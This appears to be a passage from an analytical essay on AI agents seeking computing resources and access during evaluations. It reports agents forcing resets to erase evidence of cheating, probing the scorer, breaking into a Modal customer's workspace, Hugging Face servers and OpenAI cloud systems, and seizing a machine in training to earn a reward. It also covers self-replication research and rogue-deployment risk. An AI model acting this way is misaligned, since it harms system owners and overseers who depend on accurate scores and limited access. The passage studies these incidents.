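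Some agents tried to cause a reset, though, hoping that it would load an easier version of their target or delete evidence of cheating from their transcripts. Many also agreed to experiments that could end their runs. These agents knew the flag but wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for having obtained it improperly. An agent that thought it had already failed had little to gain by continuing. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

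Suppose an agent still has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run has a 1 per cent chance of finding a method that lets 300 others pass. The expected loss is 0.02 passes and the expected gain is 3. Even an agent that valued another's pass at a hundredth of its own should agree to the experiment, because it would still value the expected gain at 0.03 passes.

This roughly follows from Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, in which an agent has a reason to survive only if surviving helps with its goals. The argument doesn't explain why the agents cared about each other's scores. One researcher suggested that training some agents to collaborate might have contributed, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

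### Other people's computers

The agents also used computers that nobody had given them. They broke into a workspace that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and on July 19 agents in later runs gained administrator control of a group of computers in OpenAI's own cloud systems.

The agents used the rented workspace mainly to reach the internet. OpenAI lists uses such as querying other services, passing on requests and publishing results, none of which lets an agent think faster or longer. The machines could also do general computing, but the agents apparently valued them for their internet access.

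OpenAI calls the agents' actions a byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluation tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
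| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The third reason comes closest to a general interest in resources. Some agents wrote that broad capabilities would be useful to their peers, which is the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. But most of the behaviour looks like an attempt to raise a score. When the AI model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent.

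### Why the agents did not stop

The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. These made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. A planner that weighs the computation it uses against the likely benefit should stop once it has good evidence that a task is impossible. But if an agent gains nothing by leaving tokens unused, even a tiny chance of success by another route is a reason to continue. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be highly persistent.

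OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. A penalty for each token used might therefore have ended many runs before the agents joined. An agent that runs longer also has more time to come across the board, so the finding doesn't show that a larger budget changes what an agent is inclined to do.

Habit probably played a part too. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for tools they weren't supposed to use. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such rewards can strengthen a general tendency to look for more access whenever the intended method fails. Still, the agents in the July incident changed their methods when blocked,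 so they weren't just repeating a fixed routine.

In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they had the instructions and software setup of OpenAI's public products. If the models had an unconditional drive for resources, their behavior would probably not depend so much on their instructions and setup.

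### Obtaining computing power when asked

Researchers testing whether a model can obtain computing power usually instruct it to do so. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), one set of instructions tells an agent to copy the model weights (the neural network's numerical parameters) from its current machine to another, set them up on that machine's graphics processors and check that the copy answers requests. The instructions name the machine the agent is running on and give it a login for the other one. The paper reports that models can do this, but the experimenters supplied the goal and part of the agent's self-model, so the result is evidence that models are able to copy themselves, not that they are inclined to.

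METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the motive to training, which rewards agents for solving problems by any means they can find. If that is right, an agent could seek extra computing power to finish a task, without any wish to survive.

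### Missing cases and uncertain motives

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reviews 18 incidents, including several from after the attack on Hugging Face. In the later incidents it describes, agents reached external systems, published malicious software or invented identities, but did not seek more processor time. OpenAI's separate account of incidents in outside evaluations also concerns internet access.

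Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the record contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so we can't tell from it how often agents behave this way. ROME's mining set off a firewall, for example, but an agent that used idle processors without sending unusual traffic might have escaped notice. People also rarely report cases in which an agent reached its limit and stopped.

The AI Scientist and ROME reports don't give the number of runs in which nothing happened. In the July case, if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6 per cent of them were on the message board. The agents also influenced each other. More than 90 per cent of those already active on the board joined the attack, so their decisions are much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be. In a rare report with a clear total, the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10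 of 122 test runs, though these didn't involve computing power.

An agent's motives are harder to establish than its actions. Its written reasoning may omit what caused its behaviour, and in controlled tests models have mostly predicted their own behaviour no better than outside observers did. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analysing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

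Offering the main model extra tokens at various prices, like the parcel planner's button, might settle some of these questions. But Wijk and colleagues had no access to the model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and ended all access, including for its own researchers.
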